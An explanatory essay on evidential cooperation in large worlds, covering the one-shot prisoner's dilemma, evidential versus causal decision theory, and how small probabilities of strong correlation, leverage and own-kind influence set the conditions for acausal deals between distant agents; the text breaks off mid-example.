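# Cooperation on a small chance of strong correlation: how risk aversion, bounded utility and limited resources change which deals are worth making

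## How agents who never meet can make a deal

In evidential cooperation, agents who cannot communicate help each other because each takes its own choice as evidence about what the others will choose. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty, and grew out of a puzzle about the prisoner's dilemma. Its most ambitious form, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), concerns agents so far apart that no signal could ever pass between them, so they cannot exchange promises or punish a cheat. Each agent must believe that their choices tend to go together, but it can hold that belief with high or low confidence.

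### The dilemma against a near-copy

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide, once and in isolation, whether to cooperate or defect. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* uses a version in which Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3.

| | Bob pays | Bob refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice pays | each gains $2 | Alice loses $1, Bob gains $3 |
| Alice refuses | Alice gains $3, Bob loses $1 | nobody gains or loses |

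If Bob pays, Alice gets $3 by refusing and $2 by paying. If Bob refuses, she breaks even by refusing and loses $1 by paying. Refusing leaves her $1 better off in both cases, so game theorists call it the dominant choice. Bob faces the same choice, so if both reason this way, they each get nothing, when they could have had $2 each by paying.

Suppose that Bob is an exact copy of Alice in exactly the same circumstances, and that both minds work deterministically. Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that only two outcomes are then possible: both pay or both refuse. Exact copies are unrealistic, so he gradually relaxes that assumption. One copy might have forgotten some childhood memory, play better basketball, or read the instructions in a different font. These differences don't affect the reasoning that leads to the choice, so Alice can still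 be very confident, though no longer certain, that her near-copy will choose as she does.

Philosophers disagree about what she should do with that confidence. The two main theories differ in which probabilities they use to calculate an act's expected utility. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

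Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probabilities, such as the probability that Bob pays given that Alice pays. It recommends the act that would be the best news. If Bob is Alice's near-copy, learning that she had paid would be excellent news for her, because he would then very probably have paid too. So she should cooperate. Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about. Alice's choice doesn't affect what happens in Bob's room, so the probability that he pays is the same whatever she does. The dominance argument therefore holds, and she should refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperation with a psychological twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign but doesn't help bring about the good outcome.

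The theories can disagree even when two agents are only slightly more likely than chance to decide alike. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) let each prisoner take $1,000 or leave it, with the partner receiving $1 million if he left it. On the evidential calculation, a prisoner should leave the $1,000 if he thinks the probability that his partner will decide as he does, averaged across his two options, is above 0.5005. Lewis himself would take the $1,000 however alike the partners were. He reasoned that taking it would leave him $1,000 better off whether or not he received the million.

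Lewis's title refers to Newcomb's problem, a better-known puzzle that he held to be the same problem in a different form. A predictor has already put a million dollars in a closed box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, or left it empty if it forecast that the agent would also take a visible thousand. Oesterheld, who favours the non-causal side, reports a survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers would take both boxes, as causal decision theorists advise, and about 20% would take only the closed one. Specialists in decision theory leaned further towards taking both. Evidential decision theory is therefore a minority position, though one with many supporters. For someone on the causal side, no degree of similarity could make it rational for Alice to pay, so the question of how much is enough does not arise.

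### Measuring influence

For anyone who does count evidence, "similarity" is too loose a notion to calculate with. What matters is how far Alice's choice should move her own estimate of Bob's:

c = P(Bob cooperates | Alice cooperates) − P(Bob cooperates | Alice does not)

This difference, c, is Alice's influence over Bob, though the word "influence" can mislead, because nothing travels from her to him. Leslie (1991) imagined a perfect double in the other half of the universe who was certain to throw a stone whenever he did, and spoke of "quasi-causing" the double's throw.

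Influence differs from the chance that two agents make the same choice. Suppose that Alice and Bob each pay nine times out of ten, for unrelated reasons. They will match 82% of the time (81% both paying, 1% both refusing), yet Alice's influence is zero, because Bob is 90% likely to pay whether or not she does. Influence also depends on what Alice already knows. If a reliable informant has told her what Bob chose, her own choice gives her almost no further evidence about his. Oesterheld concludes that the usual argument for cooperating then no longer applies, however similar they are.

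In Finnveden's example each player has an influence of 50 percentage points over the other. To see what follows, pick any two probabilities that far apart. Say that Bob pays with probability 20% if Alice refuses and 70% if she pays. Refusing then has an expected payoff of 0.2 × $3 = $0.60, and paying has one of 0.7 × $3 − $1 = $1.10. Paying is better by $0.50. The 20% was arbitrary, and it makes no difference to the comparison: with 40% and 90% the gap would be the same. Only the influence enters into it, so Alice can go straight to

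0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

and Bob, who faces the same numbers, expects the same gain.

Oesterheld gives the general rule for two agents in mirror-image positions. Each should cooperate when the benefit it stands to receive, multiplied by its influence, exceeds what it gives up by cooperating. In his illustration, whatever one agent does, the other is 80% likely to do the same. Influence is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the benefit has to be more than five thirds of what the agent gives up. Lewis's figure of 0.5005 comes from the same rule. His prisoner needs an influence of more than 0.001, which is the thousand divided by the million. Influence is twice the average probability of deciding alike, minus one, so that probability has to be more than 0.5005.

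### A deal without promises

Alice and Bob have in effect struck a deal, although neither has made an offer. A deal of this kind is a joint policy, a specification of what each party is to do, which each party works out alone. Finnveden sets out the reasoning as an idealised procedure. An agent considers everyone else who is trying to decide what to do, and searches for a policy under which each of them, counting its own influence over the others, expects to do better by playing its part than by simply pursuing its own values. "Both pay" passes that test for Alice and Bob. It is also fair and easy to hit upon, and this matters a good deal for people who cannot confer, since several policies might pass and the agents need to land on the same one. (When the two sides face different prices they must also settle how much each gives, and whether any amount suits both depends on each side's influence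 and on how cheaply each can help.)

Oesterheld uses a player called Dennis to explain why Alice doesn't work out a policy on which everyone helps Alice. Dennis decides that the rational rule is to cooperate unless your name is Dennis. His only reason for the exception is that it benefits him. Another player, Dana, who reasoned the same way would exempt Dana. So if Dennis finds himself reasoning this way, he has evidence that the other players are exempting themselves, and none that they will help him.

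Evidential cooperators also gain nothing by faking. In everyday cooperation, someone who convincingly pretends to help can collect the same reward as someone who really does, because the reward depends on what other people see. Evidential cooperators can't see each other, and as Oesterheld points out, a half-hearted contribution is evidence of half-hearted contributions elsewhere, so there is no way to get the benefit without really contributing. He also distinguishes his proposal from acausal trade in the usual sense, where two agents hold detailed models of each other and each cooperates on condition that the other does. His proposal doesn't need these models because the agents' choices already correlate.

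### Partners in a large universe

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who named this style of reasoning superrationality in 1983, tested it on twenty friends and colleagues. In Oesterheld's simplified version of the game, a player who cooperates adds $2 to the winnings of each of the other nineteen, and a player who defects adds $5 to their own. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. Fourteen of Hofstadter's twenty players defected. The six who cooperated did little to reassure him, because one had flipped a coin and another did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector.

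Oesterheld does not find this surprising. People on Earth rarely face a one-shot dilemma against someone whose thinking closely correlates with their own. They usually know a fair amount about each other and expect to meet again, so they cooperate mostly through ordinary reciprocity, and few of them reason superrationally. He thinks superrationality has little to add to dealings between neighbours. He proposed applying it to agents much further away, and called this multiverse-wide superrationality. Researchers have since renamed it ECL, the name used in the *Overview*, a list of work on the subject from the Center on Long-Term Risk, where some of that work took place.

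The proposal requires a universe with many agents, most of them out of reach. Several cosmological theories would provide one. Space may be infinite, which the physicist Max Tegmark, whom Oesterheld cites, described in 2003 as the simplest and most popular model. Other possibilities are a universe that expands and collapses repeatedly, inflation that keeps producing new universes, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Some of these are much more contested than others, but ECL requires only one of them to be true. In a universe that large, some agents will presumably have thought about the prisoner's dilemma, and some of those will have reasoned about it much as people here do.

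Most distant agents would still be useless as partners. Oesterheld is willing to suppose that 99.99% of them have never heard of superrationality, and that their choices about whether to cooperate have no correlation with ours. A large enough population can make up for this. If cooperating raises the probability that each of a billion agents cooperates by one percentage point, someone who cooperates should expect ten million more cooperators than someone who does not.

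Distant agents cannot send each other anything, so they trade by each doing, at home, something the other would value. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can achieve one more unit of her own goal, or she can produce a hundred units of what others value by founding a society rich in art and science. Another agent, who lives elsewhere, cares mainly about art, and her world has plenty of art and a lot of misery that she could easily relieve. Both agents achieve more of what they value if each does what the other values. An agent can also receive help from someone other than the agent she helped. A may help B, who can do nothing for A, because this is evidence that some C, who can help A, will do so.

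Someone who cares only about their own life or their own planet has no reason to take part in such a deal, because no kindness in another galaxy can benefit them. Many ethical theories do give distant events full weight, since suffering is bad for whoever undergoes it, wherever they are. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* treats concern for other parts of the multiverse as a requirement of the idea. Actual human concern seems more local. Oesterheld observes that most people in rich countries would save a child from a nearby pond but give little to charity, and that they tend to prefer local causes even where the same money would do more good abroad. ECL is therefore addressed to agents who accept some non-causal decision theory and who care about places they could never visit.

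### Value, ceilings and risk

The calculations for Alice and Bob treated dollars as utility. That is correct for an agent with linear value, who always values twice as much of a good twice as highly. Many agents instead have diminishing utility, where each extra unit of the good adds less than the one before. Utility can also be bounded, meaning that no amount of the good can raise it above a certain level.

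Diminishing utility need not be bounded. If an agent's utility from an amount x is the square root of x, each extra unit adds less, but utility still grows without limit. If its utility is instead x/(x + 100), it is bounded and always stays below 1. A hundred units are then worth 0.5, nine hundred are worth 0.9, and a million are worth about 0.9999.

A cautious choice can come from a curved utility function or from a dislike of risk itself, and the two are easy to mix up. Suppose Carla and Dev own nothing and are each offered a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. Each would swap the flip for any sure sum above $25, although its average payout is $50. Carla maximises expected utility, and her utility is the square root of her dollars. The $100 has a utility of 10 for her, so the flip has an expected utility of 5, the same as a sure $25. Dev values every dollar equally,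 but he treats a one-in-two chance of doing better than the worst outcome as if it were one in four, so he values the flip at a quarter of $100, which is $25.

We can tell them apart by adding $100 to both outcomes, so that the coin pays $200 or $100. Dev's price rises by exactly $100, to $125, because the gap between the outcomes hasn't changed and neither has his discount for it. Carla's price rises to about $146, because her utility curve is much straighter between $100 and $200 than near zero, so her caution largely disappears. Economists commonly call both of them risk-averse, but it is clearer to say that Carla has diminishing utility and to keep "risk aversion" for Dev's direct dislike of the gamble, which expected utility theory cannot represent.

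This matters for deals because paying $1 for a better chance of $3 is itself a gamble. Lewis noted in passing that his threshold would be somewhat higher if money had diminishing value. On Carla's square-root scale, a million dollars is worth only about 32 times as much as a thousand, so the influence that Lewis's prisoner needs could rise from 0.001 to as much as 0.03. The exact figure would depend on how likely the partner was to help anyway, which made no difference when value was linear.

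Alice also knew how much influence she had. Real agents seldom do, and some doubt they have any. An agent may think that the two choices are most likely unrelated, but that there is a small chance the two minds work so similarly that the choices almost always match. This second possibility is the strong-correlation hypothesis. Should an agent pay if it thinks there is a 99% chance that its choice is no evidence about the other's, and a 1% chance that the two match?

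## How small a probability is enough when value is linear

An agent with linear value should treat a 1% chance of a perfect match the same as a known influence of 0.01. Suppose Alice gives probability 0.01 to the strong-correlation hypothesis, H, and thinks that if H is false, her choice is no evidence about Bob's. Her influence is then 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.01. In the game where each can pay $1 to give the other $3, her expected gain from paying is 0.01 × $3 − $1 = −$0.97, so she should refuse. If Bob's payment were worth $200 to her, her expected gain would be $1, so she should pay.

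A 1% chance is therefore too small for some deals and more than enough for others. With two agents, this depends on how much each can benefit the other relative to what it gives up. With many agents on each side, it also depends on how strongly an agent's choice is evidence about the choices of others who share its values, which can make a very unlikely hypothesis matter a great deal.

### Averaging over the two possibilities

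To see why the average is enough, suppose that Bob would pay with probability 20% if H were false. If Alice pays, the probability that he pays is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208. If she refuses, it is 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. The difference is 0.01, and Bob's 20% again cancels out. Because value is linear, Alice can multiply this difference by the benefit, however large it is.

*Appendix*, a companion document to the essay *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, works through the same problem for general payoffs. It treats the "entanglement" of two decisions as all or nothing and gives Alice some probability that it holds. Uncertainty about complete entanglement is then mathematically equivalent to belief in partial entanglement. In its first example, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while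 the lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating lowers Alice's payoff by 1 whatever the other player does, and the other player's cooperation always raises it by 3, so she should cooperate if her probability of entanglement exceeds 1/3.

This answer depends on payoffs adding up. If the lone defector gets 5 instead of 4, Alice loses 2 by cooperating when Bob cooperates and 1 when he does not. Her threshold can then fall anywhere between 1/3 and 1/2, depending on how likely Bob is to cooperate if their decisions are unrelated, which she has to estimate. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) makes the corresponding assumption for distant agents, that an agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from everyone. This holds for total utilitarians, who add up well-being wherever it occurs, but not for those who care about average well-being across the multiverse, because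 the value of adding one happy life then depends on how everyone else is doing. The conditions below all assume that payoffs add up.

These calculations also assume that Alice's choice is no evidence about whether H is true. Suppose instead that H had a probability of 2% if she paid and 1% if she refused. With Bob's 20% as before, the probability that he pays would be 0.216 if she paid and 0.198 if she refused. Her influence would then be 0.018, almost twice what simple averaging gives. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, where EDT is evidential decision theory, Finnveden rules out this kind of complication by assuming that nothing Bob can observe, apart from his own choice and its effects, depends on what Alice does. He then proves that evidence about a correlation can raise or lower an agent's influence but does not change the agent's expected influence. The same algebra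 allows Alice to average her influence over the cases where H is true and where it is false.

With a single partner, a 1% chance of a perfect match and a known influence of 0.01 are the same gamble, but with many partners they differ. If she has a known influence of 0.01 over each of a billion agents who otherwise decide independently, her cooperation will almost certainly produce about ten million extra cooperators. With a 1% chance that all billion match her, it produces a billion extra cooperators if H is true and none if H is false. The expected number is ten million in both cases, so an agent with linear value is indifferent between them, though a risk-averse agent might not be.

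### When both sides expect to gain

Bob must also expect to gain from a deal, and his calculation differs from Alice's when the two face different prices. In Finnveden's example, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can transfer any amount to Alice at full value. Each has an influence of 0.5 over the other. Alice expects to gain if half of Bob's transfer is more than $1, and Bob expects to gain if his transfer is less than half of $5, so any transfer between $2 and $2.50 suits both. Finnveden suggests that $2.33 might be the natural choice, because it gives each of them the same expected gain, about 17 cents.

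He then turns this into a general test. Number Alice 1 and Bob 2, and let c₁ be Alice's influence over Bob and c₂ be Bob's influence over Alice. If Alice plays her part, she loses l₁ and Bob gains g₂. If Bob plays his, he loses l₂ and Alice gains g₁. Suppose also that Bob can scale his part by any positive factor k, so that it costs him k × l₂ and brings Alice k × g₁. Alice expects to gain if

c₁ × k × g₁ > l₁

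and Bob expects to gain if

c₂ × g₂ > k × l₂

Alice's condition sets a minimum for k, which is l₁ / (c₁ × g₁). Bob's sets a maximum, which is (c₂ × g₂) / l₂. Some value of k suits them both exactly when the minimum is below the maximum, and rearranging that gives

c₁ × c₂ × G > 1, where G = (g₂ / l₁) × (g₁ / l₂)

The first fraction in G is Alice's leverage, the benefit she can give Bob for each unit she gives up. The second is Bob's leverage. In the example above, Alice's leverage is 5 and Bob's is 1, so G is 5 × 1 = 5. Then 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.25, which is above 1 and agrees with the finding that a transfer between $2 and $2.50 would work.

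Only one party needs to be able to adjust their contribution, and it can be either one. If neither can, both conditions must hold as they stand, and a deal may fail even if the product is above 1.

The test doesn't require anyone to compare Alice's utility with Bob's. G can also be written as (g₁ / l₁) × (g₂ / l₂), where each fraction divides one agent's gain by that same agent's loss. If Alice counted in cents instead of dollars, her gain and loss would both be a hundred times larger and G would stay the same. This is useful when one party cares about art and the other about suffering, since there may be no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

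Because the test multiplies the influences, Alice and Bob can have no deal if either influence is zero. A larger group may still be able to make one. In one of Finnveden's examples, Alice has an influence of 0.5 over Bob, Bob has the same over Carol, and Carol has the same over Alice. There is no influence in the other direction, so no two of them could make a deal alone. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice gets nothing by paying Bob, because this is evidence only that Bob will pay Carol. But if she pays Carol, who has influence over her, that is evidence that Bob will also pay the person who has influence over him, which is Alice. Her expected gain is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and Bob and Carol can expect the same.

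### The threshold when both sides share the doubt

Now let Alice and Bob both give H the probability p, and let both think that their choices are unrelated if H is false. Each then has an average influence of p. Finnveden does not state a threshold for this case, but it follows from his condition in one step. The product of the influences is p × p, so a deal exists if p² × G is more than 1, which means

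p > 1/√G

| Leverage product G | Each side's leverage, if equal | Probability that H must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 33% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The top row is the original game, with $3 for each $1, and its threshold is 1/3, as in the first example from *Appendix*. In the third row, each side does a hundred times as much for the other as it gives up. Oesterheld's suffering-reducer could achieve this ratio by founding a society rich in art and science. If her partner could match it, any probability of H above 1% would be enough.

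No positive probability p is too small if the leverage, G, is large enough. If p is one in a billion, G must be more than a billion squared. That figure is absurd for any deal between two people, but linear value doesn't rule it out. The smallest sufficient p falls slowly as G grows. Halving it requires G to be four times as large, because both sides share the doubt and each needs a larger gain to make up for it.

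The two sides can give H different probabilities. If Alice gives it 4% and Bob gives it 0.25%, the product of their influences is 0.0001, the same as if both gave it 1%, so they need the same G of 10,000. Alice's greater confidence makes up for Bob's doubt because she will accept less in return for each unit she gives up and can leave more for him.

They don't need equal leverage either, although the deal may then look odd. Suppose both give H a probability of 2%, Alice can turn $1 into $10,000 for Bob, and Bob can only send money at face value. G is again 10,000, so a deal exists. Alice counts only a fiftieth of what Bob sends, so she needs more than $50 to make up for her dollar. Bob values a 2% chance of $10,000 at $200. He must therefore send her between $50 and $200 in exchange for one dollar. As p shrinks, the promised return on Alice's dollar has to grow in proportion to 1/p, and a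 cap on what Bob can send may stop the deal even though the formula allows it.

### Many agents of each kind

A single Alice and a single Bob are a poor model of ECL, which relies on there being a great many agents. In Finnveden's main example, Alice wants only to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe, and can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Bob, far away, wants only staples, and in his world a paperclip and a staple cost $6 each. Alice can make six staples for the price of one paperclip, so her leverage is 6. Bob's leverage is 1, because each staple he gives up pays for one paperclip, so G is 6. Each has an influence of only 0.1 over the other, and 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, which is far below the 1 needed for a deal.

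Finnveden then adds a vast number of other paperclip maximisers ("clippers") in Alice's position and a vast number of staple maximisers ("staplers") in Bob's. If Alice makes staples, this is evidence that staplers elsewhere are making paperclips, but also that other clippers are making staples. She counts the paperclips those clippers fail to make as losses, just like her own. An agent's influence over others who share its values is its own-kind influence, which Finnveden sets at 0.2 for both clippers and staplers.

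This additional loss makes a deal possible. When Alice and Bob were alone, Alice's decision to make staples meant a certain sacrifice, while Bob was only 10 percentage points more likely to help. In a universe full of clippers, the paperclips lost in Alice's own world are a negligible part of the total. She instead weighs a 20-point rise in the probability that each of the other clippers makes the same sacrifice against a 10-point rise in the probability that each stapler helps. The probability she weighs against that 10-point rise has therefore fallen from 1 to 0.2.

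To write this down, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of clippers and staplers, and let s₁ and s₂ be their own-kind influences. The influences c₁ and c₂ now run from any member of one group to any member of the other. Alice expects to gain if

n₂ × c₁ × k × g₁ > n₁ × s₁ × l₁

and Bob expects to gain if

n₁ × c₂ × g₂ > n₂ × s₂ × k × l₂

As before, a suitable k exists when the minimum set by the first condition is below the maximum set by the second. The result is

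(c₁ × c₂) / (s₁ × s₂) × G > 1

For clippers and staplers this is (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.2) × 6 = 1.5, so a deal exists. If the two groups are the same size, k has to be between 2 and 3. This means that for every paperclip a clipper gives up to make six staples, a stapler gives up between two and three staples to make the same number of paperclips.

The result does not depend on the numbers of agents. They appear on opposite sides of the two conditions, so changing the balance between the groups changes which values of k are acceptable, but not whether any are. If there were ten staplers for every clipper, k would have to be between 0.2 and 0.3. Each stapler would give a tenth as much as before, but with ten times as many staplers, the clippers would receive the same total.

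This requires the two groups to agree about how numerous each group is. Finnveden points out that they might reasonably disagree, because each agent may take its own existence as evidence that agents like it are common. If clippers believed that there were two of them for every stapler, and staplers believed the reverse, each group's expected benefit would be halved relative to its expected cost. With both halved, the 1.5 would fall to 0.375 and the deal would no longer be worth making. Treutlein finds a similar effect in a more general model with many types of agent. An agent weights its gains from another type by the probability it assigns to other players being of that type, and its losses by the probability that they are of its own type. An agent who was certain that everyone else shared its type would have nothing to gain from trade.

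Finnveden's condition requires a lot of common knowledge. All clippers must be in the same position as Alice, with the same beliefs about their influence, and all staplers must be in the same position as Bob. Everyone must know this, because otherwise they could not all arrive at the same terms. Finnveden is optimistic that cooperation could still work with considerable variation and uncertainty, but he accepts that this would complicate the analysis and make fair deals harder to find.

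Own-kind influence can take effect even in a fairly small universe. Finnveden notes that the formula also holds in small worlds if s₁ and s₂ are averages that include each agent's influence over itself, which is always 1. With one clipper and one stapler, both averages are 1, and the formula reduces to the two-party condition. With ten of each, the average is 0.28 and the result is about 0.77, which is still too low, but eighteen of each are just enough.

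### Relative influence

The large-world condition depends on the ratio of an agent's influence over the other group to its influence over its own kind, so shrinking every influence by the same factor changes nothing. Clippers and staplers with an influence of 0.0001 over each other and 0.0002 over their own kind would reach the same 1.5, as long as there were many more than 5,000 of each, so that each agent's own contribution remained negligible. The objection that ECL fails because influence over distant strangers must be tiny is therefore incomplete. For the objection to work, that influence must be tiny compared with influence over distant agents who share one's values.

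Agents generally resemble those who share their values more than those who do not, and greater similarity should bring greater influence. This suggests that (c₁ × c₂) / (s₁ × s₂) is below 1. Finnveden is fairly convinced that this holds in all reasonable situations, though he has not worked out exactly what the agents must believe to guarantee it. He considers a possible exception, in which someone who believes that evidential decision theory is rare among their own kind and common in the other group might have more influence over the other group than over their own. But members of the other group would have the same reason to doubt their influence over this person's kind, so the ratio should still be below 1. If he is right, a deal can work only if G is above 1, meaning that the two groups can help each other at better than an even exchange.

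How far above 1 G must be depends on the ratio, and nobody has a good estimate of it. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* uses the same ratio in a different model, where a civilisation chooses between helping its own values and helping those of a civilisation picked at random. Finnveden guesses that we correlate about a third as strongly with civilisations that don't share our values as with those that do, but says he feels "pretty clueless" about it. If both groups in a deal had a ratio of 1/3, G would have to be more than 9, and the paperclip deal would fail.

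DiGiovanni (2025) is more sceptical. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, he sketches a model of decision-making on which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He regards this as a key reason to doubt that ECL should guide anyone's actions. In Finnveden's formula, a ratio of 1/100 on each side would require G to be more than 10,000. A lone Alice and Bob need the same leverage when they give H a probability of 1%, so the deal would be no easier in a big universe.

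### An unlikely hypothesis among weak influences

Suppose the sceptic is mostly right, and clippers and staplers think it 99% likely that their choices are no evidence about the other group's choices. They give the remaining 1% to the hypothesis H, that everyone in both groups decides alike. If H is false, each agent still has some influence, a, over its own group. Finnveden does not consider this mixture, so the thresholds below are new, though derived from his large-world condition.

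Under linear value, each agent can again average over the two possibilities. With p for the probability of H, these averages are

influence over the other group = p

own-kind influence = p + (1 − p) × a

and putting them into the large-world condition gives

G > ((p + (1 − p) × a) / p)²

With a = 0.2, the own-kind average is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208. This is 20.8 times the influence over the other group, so the leverage needed is 20.8², or about 433. With a = 0.001, the own-kind average is 0.01099, and the leverage needed falls to about 1.21.

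| Own-kind influence if H is false (a) | Average own-kind influence | G must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.208 | 433 |
| 0.01 | 0.0199 | 3.96 |
| 0.001 | 0.01099 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

The probability of H is 1% in every row, yet the leverage needed ranges from 10,000 down to almost nothing. If a is 1, each agent can be sure that its own kind will do as it does, so the sacrifice is as certain as it was for a lone Alice and the threshold is the same as in the two-party case. If a is 0.001, an agent's choice is almost no evidence about what anyone else will do unless H is true. H accounts for about 91% of the agent's influence over its own kind and all of its influence over the other group, so the agent should decide almost as if H were certain.

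Suppose there are a billion agents of each kind, and each cooperator gives up one unit of what it values to create two units of what the other group values. *G* is 4. If *H* is true, a clipper who cooperates should expect all the other clippers and all the staplers to cooperate too. Compared with everyone refusing, she gains two billion units of what she values and loses one billion. If *H* is false, she should expect no additional help from the staplers and a loss of one billion times *a*.

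With a = 0.001, that loss is a million units. A 1% chance of gaining a billion adds ten million to the expected value, and a 99% chance of losing a million subtracts just under one million, so cooperating is better by about nine million units on average. With a = 0.2, the possible loss is two hundred million units, and cooperating is worse by 188 million on average. In both versions the clipper is 99% likely to be worse off for having cooperated, but when value is linear, this matters only through its effect on the average.

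It is also possible to fix G and ask how probable H must be. Rearranging the condition gives

p > a / (√G − 1 + a)

If G is 6, as in the paperclip example, the threshold is about 12% when a is 0.2 and about 0.07% when a is 0.001. For small a, the threshold is nearly proportional to a. Whether 1% is a small probability for H therefore depends on how it compares with a, the influence the agent would have over its own kind if H were false.

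H makes much less difference when the groups already have some ordinary influence on each other. Suppose Finnveden's original figures, 0.1 for influence over the other group and 0.2 for influence over one's own kind, hold if H is false. Without H, G would have to be more than 4. Giving H a probability of 1% raises the two influences to 0.109 and 0.208, which lowers the requirement only to about 3.6. H determines whether a deal is worth making only when an agent has almost no influence over the other group by any other route and little over its own kind.

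The deal also depends on H covering both groups. Under a different hypothesis, clippers would match other clippers perfectly, and staplers other staplers, but influence between the groups would stay at 0.1. If both sides gave this hypothesis a probability of 10%, own-kind influence in the paperclip example would rise from 0.2 to 0.28. The 1.5 would fall to about 0.77, and the clippers and staplers would no longer have a deal.

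## Where a small probability of strong correlation comes from

Suppose Alice gives the strong-correlation hypothesis, H, a probability of 1%. She may not know how Bob makes decisions, or she may know exactly how he makes them and still be unsure how much her own choice should count as evidence about his. The thresholds for a deal are the same in both cases, since only the probability p goes into them. The cases differ in whether anyone could ever show that her 1% was too high or too low.

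### Doubt about the algorithm and doubt about the method

Finnveden gives an example of each. In the ordinary one, Alice is confident that her decision correlates with those of certain algorithms and not others, but she doesn't know which kind Bob follows. Here p is the probability that Bob follows one of the correlated algorithms. Estimating p may be hard, but it is a familiar kind of task. If Alice knew that one person in a hundred approached dilemmas as she does, and knew nothing else about Bob, 1% would be a sensible estimate.

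In Finnveden's stranger example, Alice already has all the information about both algorithms that she will ever get, but she has no way to turn it into conditional probabilities. Finnveden suggests treating H as true if Alice would conclude, on reflection, that her influence is high. Her p is then her estimate of how likely she would be to reach that conclusion, though he admits that it is unclear what "on reflection" means.

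Alice can put both kinds of doubt into the same formulas, but doubt about the method fits badly with ordinary Bayesian reasoning, in which an agent starts with probabilities for all the possibilities and revises them as evidence comes in. A textbook Bayesian agent is certain of every truth of logic and mathematics. If Bob's algorithm is deterministic, and Alice knows it and his circumstances, then what he will do is a mathematical truth, like a digit of π. A perfect reasoner would already have worked it out and would learn nothing new from her own choice, so Alice has influence over Bob only because she can't finish the calculation.

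She therefore needs probabilities for mathematical statements she cannot prove or refute. Logical induction is one formal method for assigning them. It runs a market in which many betting strategies trade on such statements, and the strategies that predict well gain influence. But Alice may be unsure which method of assigning probabilities is right. Finnveden regards this as philosophical uncertainty, which logical induction does not capture.

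Whichever doubt Alice has, p must concern the decision she is making now. Suppose that she and Bob have acted alike in every past dilemma, but she now starts to reason about correlation and he never has. Her new reasoning may lead her to act differently from him. Their record is good evidence for H only if they would still act alike when she uses that record as a reason to pay.

The source of the doubt also affects whether H is realistic when there are many partners. If each of a billion distant agents has an independent 1% chance of running an algorithm like Alice's, her average influence over them is almost certainly about 0.01, which is different from a 1% chance of matching them all. Defenders of ECL make this point when critics object that it gambles on a remote possibility. They find it odd to believe that one probably influences nobody but might influence everybody, unless one is very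 confident in causal decision theory.

If the right method gives a high conditional probability for one mind of a certain type, it gives the same probability for all minds of that type, so doubt about the method doesn't spread out in this way. A small chance of a match with everyone is therefore most likely to come from this philosophical doubt, where p is hardest to defend.

### Guesses about the size

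The published guesses concern relative influence, meaning an agent's influence over those with other values divided by its influence over those who share its values. Finnveden makes a "clueless" guess of a third for distant civilisations. Elsewhere, discussing people who disagree about whether to focus on creating good futures or on preventing suffering, he guesses that his choices are at least 10% as much evidence about people with other values as about people who share his. He says he is quite uncertain and that the figure sums over his uncertainty.

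He argues that the case for cooperating looks much the same whatever an agent values, so accepting it should be evidence about how people with all kinds of values respond to it. But he also argues that a particular decision may be evidence mostly about people who closely resemble the decider, and shared values may be part of that resemblance. He thinks our choices are less likely to be evidence about distant AI systems than about evolved aliens, because the minds of AI systems, and the decisions they face, probably differ more from ours.

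Some estimates of the stakes only make sense if relative influence is not negligible. Finnveden tentatively suggests that ECL with evolved aliens makes it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to benefit distant civilisations. Oesterheld said in conversation that, for his own values, acting on ECL was worth roughly as much as multiplying his resources, and those of like-minded agents he strongly influences, by 1.5 to 5.

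None of these figures is an estimate of p, and a guess about relative influence is compatible with very different values of it. Take the mixture from the previous section, where an agent has influence over the other group only if H is true, and has influence a over its own kind if H is false. Relative influence is then

p / (p + (1 − p) × a)

For this to equal 10%, p must be 10% if a is 1, about 2.2% if a is 0.2, and about 0.01% if a is 0.001. The leverage product, G, must exceed 100 in all three cases.

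Anyone who forms such a guess by averaging over hypotheses also has to average the influences first and then take their ratio, because the deal condition uses the average influences. Suppose Alice gives H a probability of 10%, and a is 0.001. Her average influence is 0.1 over the other group and 0.1009 over her own kind, so relative influence is about 99% and a G of 1.02 is enough. Averaging relative influence directly, which is 1 if H is true and 0 if it is false, would give 10% and wrongly suggest that G must exceed 100.

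### Estimates that no outcome can correct

Suppose Alice asks a colleague, Erin, how likely Bob is to pay. They agree on 90% if Alice pays. If she refuses, Alice thinks the probability would be 30% and Erin thinks 85%. Alice's influence is therefore 0.6 by her own estimate and 0.05 by Erin's. In the game where each player can pay $1 to give the other $3, Alice expects to gain 80 cents by paying, and Erin expects her to lose 85 cents.

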